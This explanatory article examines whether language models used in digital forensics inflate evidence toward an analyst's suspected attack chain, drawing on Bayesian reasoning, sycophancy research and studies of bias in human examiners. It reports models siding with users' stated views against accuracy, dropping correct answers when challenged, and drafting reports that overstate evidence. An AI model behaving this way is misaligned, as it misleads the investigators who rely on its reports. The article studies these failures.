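# Do language models bend forensic evidence toward the investigator's hypothesis?

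## What a forensic analyst asks a language model, and where a suspicion enters

Digital forensics is the work of recovering and interpreting data from computers, phones and networks to establish what happened. It overlaps with incident response, which is the work of investigating, containing and repairing suspected security breaches. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people in both fields have been asking questions about evidence to large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An analyst who does this often already suspects a particular attack, and that suspicion easily ends up in the question. The model may then overstate how well the evidence supports it, and the analyst may mistake their own guess for a second opinion.

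Psychologists have tested whether fingerprint examiners and other human experts are swayed by learning what the detective believes before they look at the evidence, and some forensic laboratories have procedures to keep such information from them. The questions of whether language models have the same weakness and whether the same procedures help are much newer.

### From a trace to a report

*Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines digital forensics as identifying, collecting, preserving, analysing and presenting digital evidence in a way that a court can accept. The evidence consists of artefacts, which are single traces left on a system, such as log entries, file timestamps or login records. One artefact rarely means much alone, so investigators link them. For example, two events may follow each other in time, the same file may turn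 up on two machines, or an account may belong to a known person. Many of these links are inferences. A log can show that someone used an account at two in the morning, but the investigator has to infer that it was the account's owner.

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Improving Digital Forensic Investigation* (Wickramasekara, Breitinger and Scanlon, 2024) describes the usual order of work as recognising an incident, collecting and preserving the evidence, examining it, and writing a report, possibly for a court. At the recognition stage, before anyone has examined a log, investigators set out the types of evidence they expect to find. Such expectations are a normal part of the job, and searching millions of log lines would be hard without them.

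During the examination, investigators sort the artefacts into a timeline of the event. If the event involves an intruder, the timeline becomes an attack chain, the ordered steps they think the intruder took. For example, the intruder might steal a password by phishing (sending a fake message that tricks someone into giving it up), log in remotely and steal data.

Inside companies, the work typically starts with an alert. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, receives many alerts, most of them harmless. Alert triage means deciding, from an alert and the logs around it, whether there is a real attack. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triage from the closer investigations that follow a confirmed incident, such as searches for lateral movement (connections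 through which an intruder could control further machines) and data exfiltration (sensitive data leaving the system). The paper's test set, AuditBench, assumes that the analyst and the model begin with an alert or some other pointer to particular log lines. That seems realistic, and it means a person or a detector has usually raised a suspicion before the model gets involved.

### What the models do

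Much of the everyday use is routine. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one security centre sent to GPT-4 over ten months. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 31% of those queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners and collected 15 uses, including searching logs, summarising threat reports, triaging alerts and drafting incident reports. Most liked models for repetitive language work, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as incident analysis. The interviews began in January 2025, so some of that reluctance may be out of date.

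The simplest way to give a model evidence is to paste it in. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees, who didn't know how to read a log from a Cisco wireless controller, gave the model the device's manual and then the log. A model used this way receives only what the person chose to paste.

The alternative is an agent, a language model that can use tools over several steps, for example to search logs or run queries. *Chances and Challenges of the Model Context Protocol in Digital Forensics* (Hilgert, Jakobs and colleagues, 2025) discusses one standard for connecting models to tools, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. If an investigator wants to know which groups a user account belongs to, a tool can return the raw Windows registry (the system's settings database) as text and leave all the interpretation to the model, or it can work out the membership with ordinary, testable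 code and return only the answer. Hilgert and colleagues prefer the second approach for artefact analysis because it leaves the model little room to misread the data. Their argument is theoretical and works best for questions with a mechanical answer. A tool can establish that a login took place, but deciding whether the login was part of a theft still requires interpretation.

Agents of this kind were in use by 2026. Banstola, Irving and colleagues built one for the security centre of a large university (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). The analyst enters a ticket number or pastes an alert, and the agent fetches the ticket, queries the logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report for the analyst to check. Cadet, Koh and colleagues describe a system that answers forensic questions, such as which machine an attacker infected, and rebuilds whole attack sequences from network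 and login records (*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, 2026).

At the RSA security conference, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, showed agents completing an investigation of a compromised machine in 14 minutes, which normally takes an analyst about a day. The agents ran on Protocol SIFT, a framework that connects them to more than 200 incident response tools, by SANS's count. It is still a research project, and SANS warns that nobody has validated it for forensic soundness and that its results are not admissible in court. Forensic Focus' *DFIR News, 28 Oct 2026* (2026) reported that Cellebrite Genesis, a commercial product, also brings such agents to digital investigations.

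### A night on the file server

Imagine a company whose analyst comes in on a Tuesday morning and finds three artefacts:

- At 02:14 someone logged in to the file server remotely, with an administrator's user name and the correct password.
- At 02:31 a new archive, one compressed file holding many others, appeared on the server. It is 38 gigabytes in size.
- From 02:47 the server sent roughly 38 gigabytes over an encrypted connection to an address outside the company.

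The analyst suspects an attack chain of four steps: phishing, a stolen password, a remote login to the file server and data theft. The mundane alternative is that the administrator logged in at night to do maintenance, packed up the shared folders and sent them to an off-site backup.

All three artefacts fit both stories, and two steps of the suspected chain, the phishing and the theft of the password, have left no artefact here. If a model's report on these records states that the attacker got the password by phishing, that claim came from the analyst's suspicion or the model's general idea of how attacks go, not from the server. Other evidence could distinguish the two stories, such as the administrator's mailbox, the maintenance calendar, the backup software's own log, the owner of the outside address, or the traffic from previous nights.

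A security manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night "ticked all the boxes for an exfiltration alert". The manager attributed this to the model not knowing the company's routines. Anand and colleagues also found that models often reported harmless activity as an attack. So a model might call the file-server transfer a theft even if nobody had suggested it. A fair test of the analyst's influence therefore has to compare the model's answers to a suspicious question and a neutral one about the same logs.

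### Where the suspicion gets in

A suspicion enters most obviously through the wording of the question. A leading version for the file server would be: "An attacker phished our administrator, used the stolen password to get into the file server and stole data. Use these logs to reconstruct how the theft happened." A neutral version would be: "These are the file server's logs for last night. What do they record, which explanations fit, and what further evidence would tell those explanations apart?" A middle option is to state the suspicion and ask whether the logs support it. This allows the model to answer no, unlike the leading version, which assumes the theft occurred and asks only how.

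Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, ran into this problem while building SIABENCH, a test of models on incident analysis. They took their questions from training exercises for security staff, and many presupposed the answer. One asked which address was responsible for a port scan, a search for open entry points on a machine. The team changed it to ask whether there was any evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address was responsible. GPT-4o-mini answered the original question by looking at overall traffic between machines, and it named the wrong address. When given the neutral question, it counted connections port by port and named the right one.

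The same paper describes a case in which the leading question worked better than the neutral one. When asked for the full address of the PHP file (a type of web page) that the attacker had visited, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched a memory image for ".php" and found it. The neutral question left out the file type, and the model searched for programs and archives instead, found nothing and stopped. A leading question can contain a useful clue, which may be lost when the question is reworded to remove bias.

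These are two one-off examples with models that are now old, so they don't measure an effect. Unlike in the file-server case, the suspected events, the port scan and the PHP visit, had happened, so neither example shows what a model does with a false suspicion. Testing the file-server case would require an experiment that keeps the forensic evidence the same and varies the attack chain the analyst suspects, and no such experiment seems to have been published.

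An analyst can also type a neutral question and still pass on a suspicion through the ticket. In one of Banstola and colleagues' cases, an alert included a link to a known piece of password-stealing malware only as background documentation, and the agent's draft treated the malware as if it were on the machine. For the file server, a ticket titled "Possible data theft" might be enough to suggest a theft. An earlier analyst's note can have a similar effect. If the night shift wrote "stolen password, probably last week's phishing", the model used in the morning receives that line along with the logs, and little marks it as a guess.

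The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, is harder to notice because it stays the same from case to case. Banstola and colleagues let analysts write their own, including the order in which the agent tries its tools and when it drops a line of inquiry. An instruction to stop after confirming a large outbound transfer would end the file-server investigation before the agent reached the maintenance calendar. The system prompt can also help. Cadet and colleagues put a short description of the network into their prompt, and mentioning the nightly backup there would give the model the innocent explanation from the start.

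An analyst's suspicion can also enter through the choice of logs. In Cadet and colleagues' system, a library of prepared queries, each for a particular kind of suspicious activity, decides which data reach the model. The team developed the library for the same attack types they then tested it on. Some selection is unavoidable, because a single incident can produce millions of log entries, but it limits what the model can conclude. When Cadet and colleagues supplied only intrusion alerts, the system could not identify whose accounts were involved, because such alerts contain no login records. An analyst who is sure of a theft might supply the login and network logs but leave out the backup software's log. Rewording the question would not fix that. An agent with access to the backup log could in principle find it, but only if it searched for it.

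### Names for the errors

Several overlapping terms describe what can go wrong. Contextual bias, a term from research on human examiners, is a change in an examiner's judgement caused by information irrelevant to the evidence. For example, an examiner might find the login more sinister after hearing that the administrator is unpopular. Confirmation bias is seeking, selecting or reading evidence in ways that fit what one already believes. For example, the analyst who suspects phishing might search the mail server for phishing messages but never open the maintenance calendar.

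Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the view a user has expressed at the expense of accuracy, so agreeing with a user for good reason doesn't count. If the analyst suspects theft because phishing messages reached the administrator last week, that suspicion gives the model real information. The model should then lean somewhat further toward theft, and how much further depends on the probabilities.

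A framing effect occurs when the wording of a task changes the answer while the evidence stays the same. For example, "describe the exfiltration" and "describe the transfer" might get different answers from the same log, even if nobody holds an opinion. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first answer or value seen, such as a risk score of 90 at the top of the ticket. The leading question about the file server both expresses a view and frames the task, so if it changes the model's answer, the cause could be sycophancy or framing.

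For the same reason, a wrong verdict of theft reveals little about how the model reached it. The model may have agreed with a user who believed there was a theft. It may have deferred to an authority or a tool, such as a senior investigator's note or a detector that had labelled the transfer "exfiltration", when the user had no opinion. Or it may have guessed theft after reading the login record, then explained away the backup schedule when it turned up. An experimenter can tell these apart by putting the claim first in the user's message, then in a tool's output, and then leaving it out so that the model has to reach its own conclusion. An analyst who deletes their own opinion from the question addresses only the first problem, and the model can still be misled by a mislabelled alert or by its own early guess from one log line.

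## When a suspicion should change the reading of evidence, and why models may overdo it

Probability theory offers a way to work out how much an analyst's suspicion should count, and at what point in the reasoning.

### The odds on the file server

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to follow in odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one chance of an attack against nine chances of something innocent, which is a probability of 10%. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

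odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the odds of an attack before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an artefact is if there was an attack than if there wasn't. If a remote login at two in the morning occurs in 40% of thefts like this one and on 20% of ordinary maintenance nights, its likelihood ratio is 2. If it were equally common in both, the ratio would be 1 and the login should not change the odds, however sinister it looks.

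Suppose the analyst puts the prior odds of an attack at 1 to 9, and each of the three artefacts (the login, the archive and the transfer) has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the artefacts are independent, the ratios multiply to 8, and the odds become 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17 or about 47%. That is high enough to justify checking the backup software's log, but too low to justify calling the police.

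Suppose the suspicion makes each artefact look slightly more incriminating, so that the analyst or the model reads each ratio as 3. The product is 27, the odds are 27 to 9, and the probability is 75%. None of the three readings is far off, but the errors multiply. Over ten artefacts, the same exaggeration would inflate the odds almost 58-fold.

Assuming independence overstates the evidence here. Anyone who builds a 38-gigabyte archive at night, whether a thief or an administrator, probably means to send it somewhere, so the transfer adds little once the archive is known. Counting the two as one artefact gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. A model that lists every trace as a further "indicator of compromise" can overstate a case in this way even when it has not been told of a suspicion.

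In this calculation, the suspicion can properly raise the prior, for example if phishing messages reached the administrator last week, and it can direct the search, for example to the administrator's mailbox. It should not turn a 2 into a 3. A leading question makes that error easy because it covers only half of the ratio, how well the records fit a theft, and leaves out how well they fit a backup.

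### Counting one suspicion twice

Some background facts do change the ratio, and *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) gives a test for identifying them. A fact is task-relevant if it changes the probability of the evidence under at least one of the competing explanations. For a fingerprint examiner, a curved surface is task-relevant because curvature distorts prints. A confession is not, because two prints from the same finger look equally alike whether or not its owner confessed. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a former advisory body to the US Department of Justice, recommends in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* that examiners rely only on task-relevant information.

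On the file server, a backup scheduled for 02:30 passes the test because it makes the archive and the transfer far more probable without a theft. The security manager's certainty that this was a theft fails it. Last week's phishing messages are a harder case because they make an attack more likely but hardly affect what an intruder or a backup would leave on the server. They should therefore raise the prior probability of an attack without changing how the logs are read.

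An analyst deciding whether to disconnect the server needs the prior as well as the logs, so telling the model about the phishing is reasonable. But an analyst who forgets having done so may count the phishing twice. Suppose the odds were 1 to 27 before anyone knew of the phishing, which multiplies them by 3 to give the 1 to 9 used above. The model takes the phishing into account, reads the logs correctly and reports 47%. The analyst assumes this figure leaves out the phishing and multiplies the odds by 3 again. The odds are now 24 to 9, or 73%, although the model made no mistake. If the model had also given each artefact a ratio of 3, the analyst would end up at 90%.

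Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a related circle, in which a chatbot makes up examples to suit the user's hypothesis. They assume a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but believes that the examples come from the world. Averaged over many such users, they prove, the probability given to each hypothesis is the same after the conversation as before, so the users have learned nothing. Any one user, however, grows steadily more confident in the hypothesis they happened to bring. (Batista and Griffiths also tested this on people, in an experiment on discovering number rules that comes up later.)

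The proof applies even to careful analysts with no confirmation bias, provided they mistake invented material for observation. A model describing how phishing "typically" leads to a theft like this one might mention three plausible details, each twice as likely in a theft as in a backup. If the analyst treats these as findings instead of checking each one against the logs, they shift the odds as much as three real artefacts would.

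### The case for giving examiners more context

Some forensic scientists reject the Commission's restriction, arguing that an experienced examiner who knows the rest of the case will get more answers right. In *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) call this a persistent counterargument to keeping context from examiners.

The argument for letting examiners see other evidence has some force. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) describes how Curley, Munro and Lages defended it with results suggesting that fingerprint experts are sometimes more reliable when they know the DNA result. One would expect this, because DNA analysis is the more reliable method. Laboratories can also now test the sweat and skin in a fingerprint for DNA, so the two methods will usually point to the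 same person. An examiner who relies on the DNA result when the print is smudged will therefore be right more often.

Kukucka, a psychologist, replied that an untrained person could also score well by copying the DNA result, but nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert. A court that heard both results would believe it had two independent findings when the second largely repeated the first. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because relying on the DNA result makes the examiner right more often but also makes the court more likely to go wrong.

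Both sides can be correct, because Curley and colleagues care about the examiner's own accuracy, while their critics care about what the examiner adds to everything else the court knows. Likewise, a model's report that uses all the context may well be the most accurate one available if nobody will combine it with other evidence. But when an analyst, a manager and perhaps a court will each add what they know, the report's value lies in what it contributes independently. The practical harm is harder to establish, since Sikorski and Gebharter concede that nobody has tested how irrelevant context affects real verdicts, and they doubt that anyone could.

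Too little context also does damage. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) discusses cases in which laboratories ran useless or even harmful analyses because they had misunderstood the facts. A model that doesn't know about the nightly backup can go wrong in a similar way.

### Lower thresholds and better discrimination

An examiner or a model has to decide how strong the evidence must look before reporting a match or a theft. Lowering this decision threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Better discrimination makes real and harmless cases easier to tell apart, so the examiner or model can catch more real cases with fewer false alarms.

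The table shows the difference for 100 real thefts and 100 harmless transfers. The figures are illustrative and come from a textbook signal detection model, in which cases of each kind vary in how suspicious they look and some harmless transfers look as suspicious as some thefts.

| Situation | Thefts reported (hits) | Harmless transfers reported (false alarms) | Hits per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
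| Neutral question | 69 | 16 | 4.3 |
| Leading question that lowers the threshold | 84 | 31 | 2.7 |
| Neutral question plus the backup log, which improves discrimination | 89 | 11 | 8.1 |

With the leading question, the model finds 15 more thefts but also wrongly reports 15 more harmless transfers as thefts, so it gets 153 of the 200 cases right either way. A test that used only real attacks would leave out these false reports and show a clear improvement from the leading question.

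The last column is also the likelihood ratio of the model's verdict. An analyst who starts from odds of 1 to 9 on theft should move to about 32% after a verdict of "theft" on the neutral question, but only to 23% after the same verdict on the leading one. The analyst sees the same word in both cases and cannot tell from the report which threshold produced it. A later section covers experiments on whether suggestions shift models' thresholds.

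Thompson calculated how such a shift would affect fingerprint evidence by fitting a signal detection model to the most extensive study of fingerprint examiners' accuracy, in which researchers knew the true source of every print. At the threshold those examiners used, a reported identification had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation (on a scale of how similar prints from different fingers look) cut the ratio to about 250, and lowering it by about one standard deviation cut it to 39.

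He then put the examiner into a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) that represents a very simple legal system. An eyewitness identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if the eyewitness and the examiner both identify the suspect, and convicts half the time if the eyewitness identifies the suspect and the examiner is undecided. With thresholds close to those in the study, the court convicts 62.4% of the guilty and 1.6% of the innocent. Lowering the thresholds by one standard deviation raises the conviction rate for the guilty by about a fifth, to 74.4%, and nearly quadruples the rate for the innocent, to 6.3%.

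Albright and colleagues treat this as proof against the argument for context, which seems slightly too strong. In Thompson's calculation, the threshold drops for guilty and innocent suspects alike. Defenders of context would answer that incriminating information turns up more often against the guilty, so a good examiner would lower the threshold mostly for them. Thompson accepts that this could help if examiners did it reliably, but he doubts they can because they hear about the rest of the case from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted.

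His own figures also include a case where a lower threshold gives a better result. He scored each correct verdict as +1, each false acquittal as −1 and each false conviction as −10. When 90% of suspects are guilty, moving from the study's approximate threshold to the lowest one he tried raises the overall score from 31 to 49. When only 10% are guilty, the same change lowers it from 77 to 15.

Alert triage looks more like the second case, since most alerts are harmless, but the consequences of mistakes may differ. A missed theft can do a company far more damage than an hour spent investigating a backup, so a security team could sensibly choose a low threshold for opening an investigation and a high one for naming a culprit. Thompson thinks forensic scientists should set their thresholds together with legal professionals, because science alone can't determine how to weigh false convictions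 against false acquittals. A company can make that kind of choice too, but not if the threshold changes with the wording of each analyst's question.

### Why training may produce agreement

The usual explanation for why a language model would lean toward the user's view is how developers train it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to requests. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the preferred kind. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these comparisons to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers.

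Early studies gave conflicting evidence on whether training on human preferences makes models agree with users. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither added to nor removed this tendency (reported in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. The second finding became the standard explanation. It seemed to be supported in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

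*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how the raters' preferences could reach the model. In its idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and the extra reward for agreeing doubles the odds. Odds of 3 to 7 become 6 to 7, and the model now agrees 46% of the time. The doubling changes the odds as a likelihood ratio of 2 would, but without any evidence to justify it. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same doubling would raise that to 2%. The shift is therefore largest where the model was unsure, as it may well be about ambiguous records like those on the file server.

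They also checked how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. For each question containing a mistake, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then drew several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers increased agreement on the questions where agreement had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the rest. Preference training can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on which answers the raters prefer and the reward model scores higher.

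Later work attributes much of the sycophancy to training that comes before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of small open models, using three tests. After instruction tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Human raters may still be partly responsible, because much of the instruction data was written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training.

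In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for OLMo 3, one of the same models. When they challenged its correct answers to factual questions, it gave up 12% of them after instruction tuning and 32% after preference training. The preference data contained no open examples of caving in. Much of it paired a "good" answer from a large model with a "bad" one from a small model, and the large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on these pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%. A developer could therefore make a model more sycophantic with data in which each example looks harmless.

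Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues' challenges on factual questions escalated to arguments and citations, while Blank and colleagues averaged results over eleven short challenges of varying force. Both teams found that another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less likely to abandon correct answers after preference training. The training recipe seems to matter more than whether it includes a preference stage.

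Yao and colleagues suggest that the word sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. They studied 13 versions of open models, from pretrained to released, on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured the model's lead (the log-odds of its own answer over a wrong one) and how much of that lead a suggestion removed. The model changes its answer only if the suggestion removes the whole lead.

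Claims in the question already influenced every pretrained model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Even "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. If that carries over to forensic questions, a ticket title that merely mentions data theft could have some effect. Later training made the preferred answer's lead over the other options 2 to 20 times larger, so released models changed their answers less often, though suggestions didn't necessarily shift them any less. A low flip rate can therefore reflect a large lead rather than an ability to weigh suggestions well, and a model with such a lead will also keep its wrong answers.

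The tendency to give way in conversation came mostly from training after pretraining. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped them more often. Suggesting a specific alternative had an even stronger effect. "I think the answer is X" flipped 12–52% of correct answers when it came with the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply. A model may therefore be more likely to accept an analyst's suspicion if the analyst asks a neutral question, reads "probably a backup" and then types "I think it was theft" than if the analyst states the suspicion at the start. The models tested had about 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so the figures may not apply to a current model that reasons at length over logs.

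Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a stated opinion enters the model's processing early and biases its retrieval of the answer. Disabling a small set of the components that carry the opinion greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues, cited by Batista and Griffiths, pointed to late layers, where the model seemed to override knowledge it had already retrieved. The difference could matter for forensic use, because an early influence would resemble reading each artefact as a 3 instead of a 2, while a late one would be closer to reading the logs correctly and then reporting what the user wanted to hear.

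## Experiments on human examiners who were given case information

Psychologists usually test for contextual bias by giving examiners the same evidence with different information about the case and comparing their answers. But examiners also disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, without any case information. An experiment therefore has to show that case information changes answers by more than this existing variation, and some of the best-known experiments don't quite show that.

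### One set of files, four stories about the suspect

The human experiment closest to the file-server case comes from digital forensics itself. Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, gave 53 examiners the same evidence file, which held what an ordinary work computer would hold, such as documents, emails, chats and browsing history. Everyone read the same scenario, in which somebody had leaked confidential information. What else they learned depended on their group:

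- The "strong guilt" group learned that the suspect had confessed.
- The "weak guilt" group learned of a wage conflict in which the suspect had sided with the workers.
- The "innocence" group received information suggesting that the suspect was innocent.
- The control group received only the scenario.

According to Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, the examiners came from eight countries (Canada, Denmark, Finland, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom), and most had at least some background in criminal investigation. They worked alone and could not consult colleagues.

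Sunde and Dror chose 11 traces in the file and looked for them in the examiners' reports. Some, such as emails and chats, were easy to find and others were harder, but none required more than basic skills. Nobody found all 11. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that 26% of the examiners found one to four traces, 66% found five to eight, and 8% found more than eight.

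The innocence group found the fewest traces, the control group found more, and the guilt groups found the most. However, examiners who were told of the confession found hardly any more than the control group. Those given the weak hint about the wage conflict had a higher count, and this is the only difference that Forensic Magazine describes as significant.

It seems odd that a hint would have more effect than a confession. Perhaps examiners who hear of a confession see less need to dig, while those who hear only part of a motive look for the rest. The difference could also be chance, because 53 people in four groups is only about 13 per group. If individual counts have a standard deviation of two traces, which roughly fits the spread above, the averages of two groups of 13 would have to differ by about 1.6 traces to be significant. If a confession led examiners to find one more trace each,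 the experiment would probably have missed it. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, so the size of the weak-guilt effect is uncertain too.

All 11 traces were really in the file, so finding more of them was not a mistake. The weak-guilt group did the most complete job and the innocence group the least. The case information seems to have affected how hard the examiners looked, or where. This differs from reading a likelihood ratio of 2 as a 3, and it may be harder to spot, because a report doesn't list the traces its author missed.

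Sunde and Dror measured consistency separately for observing a trace, interpreting it and drawing a conclusion, and it was low at all three stages. They used a coefficient on which 0.80 or more counts as strong agreement and anything below 0.667 as inadequate. For observations, the highest values were 0.51 in the strong-guilt group and 0.44 in the innocence group, so even examiners given the same files and the same story reported different traces. These two groups had the most definite stories, which may be why they agreed most, since a clear story could send people to the same folders. Sunde and Dror warn that "consistency does not imply accuracy". The case information affected how many traces examiners found, while their interpretations and conclusions mainly stood out for how much they varied.

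The experiment varied what examiners believed about a person's guilt, whereas the analyst in the file-server case holds a belief about a sequence of events. An examiner who expects "phishing, stolen password, remote login, theft" has an idea of where to look as well as whom to blame, so the effect on the search might be larger. Research on physical crime scenes offers some support for this. The literature review *Decision-making at the crime scene* found that investigators search for traces based on narratives about what the offender may have done, although it also describes the research as limited.

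### Fingerprint examiners and their own earlier decisions

Most of the other evidence concerns comparisons, in which an examiner decides whether two patterns come from the same source. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested sometime in the following year but didn't know when.

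For each expert, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that the same person had declared a match in 2000, during a real investigation. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the case, confirmed every match. A colleague then handed the expert the pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. In that case, the FBI had identified Brandon Mayfield, an innocent man, and other examiners had verified the identification. The researchers told the experts to ignore the background story and let them take as long as they liked. One expert again called their pair a match, three called theirs a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

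In the critical review *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues object that five people are too few to generalise from and that the study had no control group. Dror and colleagues had anticipated the first objection, arguing that even if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the new ones had changed their minds, roughly a tenth of the sample (four out of 50, or 8%) would still have been susceptible. This doesn't address the missing control group, because some experts would change a five-year-old decision even without being told a story about the case.

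In a later paper, *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, Dror and Rosenthal (2008) analysed repeated decisions by six fingerprint experts. When the experts saw old prints again with no added information, their decisions agreed with the earlier ones 89% of the time. If experts spontaneously change 11% of their decisions, the chance that at least four out of five experts would each change a given decision is below one in a thousand. Even at a rate of 30%, it would be about 3%. Chance therefore seems an unlikely explanation, despite the tiny sample.

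The bigger limitation is how strongly the context pointed to one answer. Someone who learns that a pair of prints is a notorious false match has excellent grounds for believing that the prints don't match, and hardly needs to look at them. The information is still irrelevant to the examiner's task by Thompson's test, but the experiment shows what happens when the context practically gives the answer away, and an analyst's hunch about phishing is much weaker evidence.

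A milder version produced the figure that people quote most often. Dror and Charlton led fingerprint examiners to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, and the examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements, according to the summary by Stewart and Kukucka (2025) in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. If examiners change about 11% of their decisions anyway, the stories account for only roughly 6 of those 17 percentage points, and the study's six participants are too few to establish a difference of that size. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* notes that earlier work had found changed decisions both with and without biasing information, so the 17% should not be used on its own as a measure of bias.

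Examiners can also get suggestions from software. Fingerprint examiners often work from a ranked list of candidates from a database search. Dror and other colleagues shuffled such lists before examiners saw them. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. This is probably the closest fingerprint equivalent of a security alert with a risk score.

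### A DNA study without a comparison group

A DNA mixture contains DNA from more than one person, and it can be hard to tell who contributed to it. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used a mixture from a real gang rape case. One of the assailants had testified against another man in exchange for a lower sentence. The original analysts concluded that the accused man could not be excluded as a contributor, and they knew that the testimony would have been disallowed without that finding, as Forensic Resources' *DNA mixture analysis* explains.

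Dror and Hampikian gave the same DNA data to 17 other examiners without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

Researchers often cite this as a demonstration of contextual bias. Stewart and Kukucka, for example, write that analysts formed different opinions if they knew about the plea bargain. But none of the 17 examiners received that information. The study compared them with the analysts in one real case, who may have differed in other ways, such as their laboratory's rules for reading mixtures. And since one examiner reached the original conclusion without knowing about the plea bargain, the original analysts might have done so too. To isolate its effect, the experiment needed a second group of examiners who received the same data and were also told about the plea bargain.

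The study does show how much competent people can disagree about a difficult mixture. Larger exercises found the same. Curley and colleagues describe one in which 108 laboratories interpreted mixtures from five mock crimes, with up to four contributors each, and their interpretations varied significantly. Bias could influence interpretations that vary this much, but the variation doesn't prove that it did.

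### What the whole body of research supports

In their systematic review *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, first published in 2019, Cooper and Meterko found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Twenty-two analyzed results from forensic practitioners or trainees, and three of those studies also included students in the analysis. The other seven mostly used students or the general public. Eleven studies were about fingerprints, and no other discipline had more than three. Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 too flawed to provide useful evidence.

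They concluded that several kinds of information affect examiners' judgements. Nine studies supported this for details about the suspect or the crime, four for how examiners receive comparison samples (for example, one suspect's sample alone instead of several people's), and four for knowing an earlier examiner's decision. The night-shift note on the file server resembles an earlier examiner's decision.

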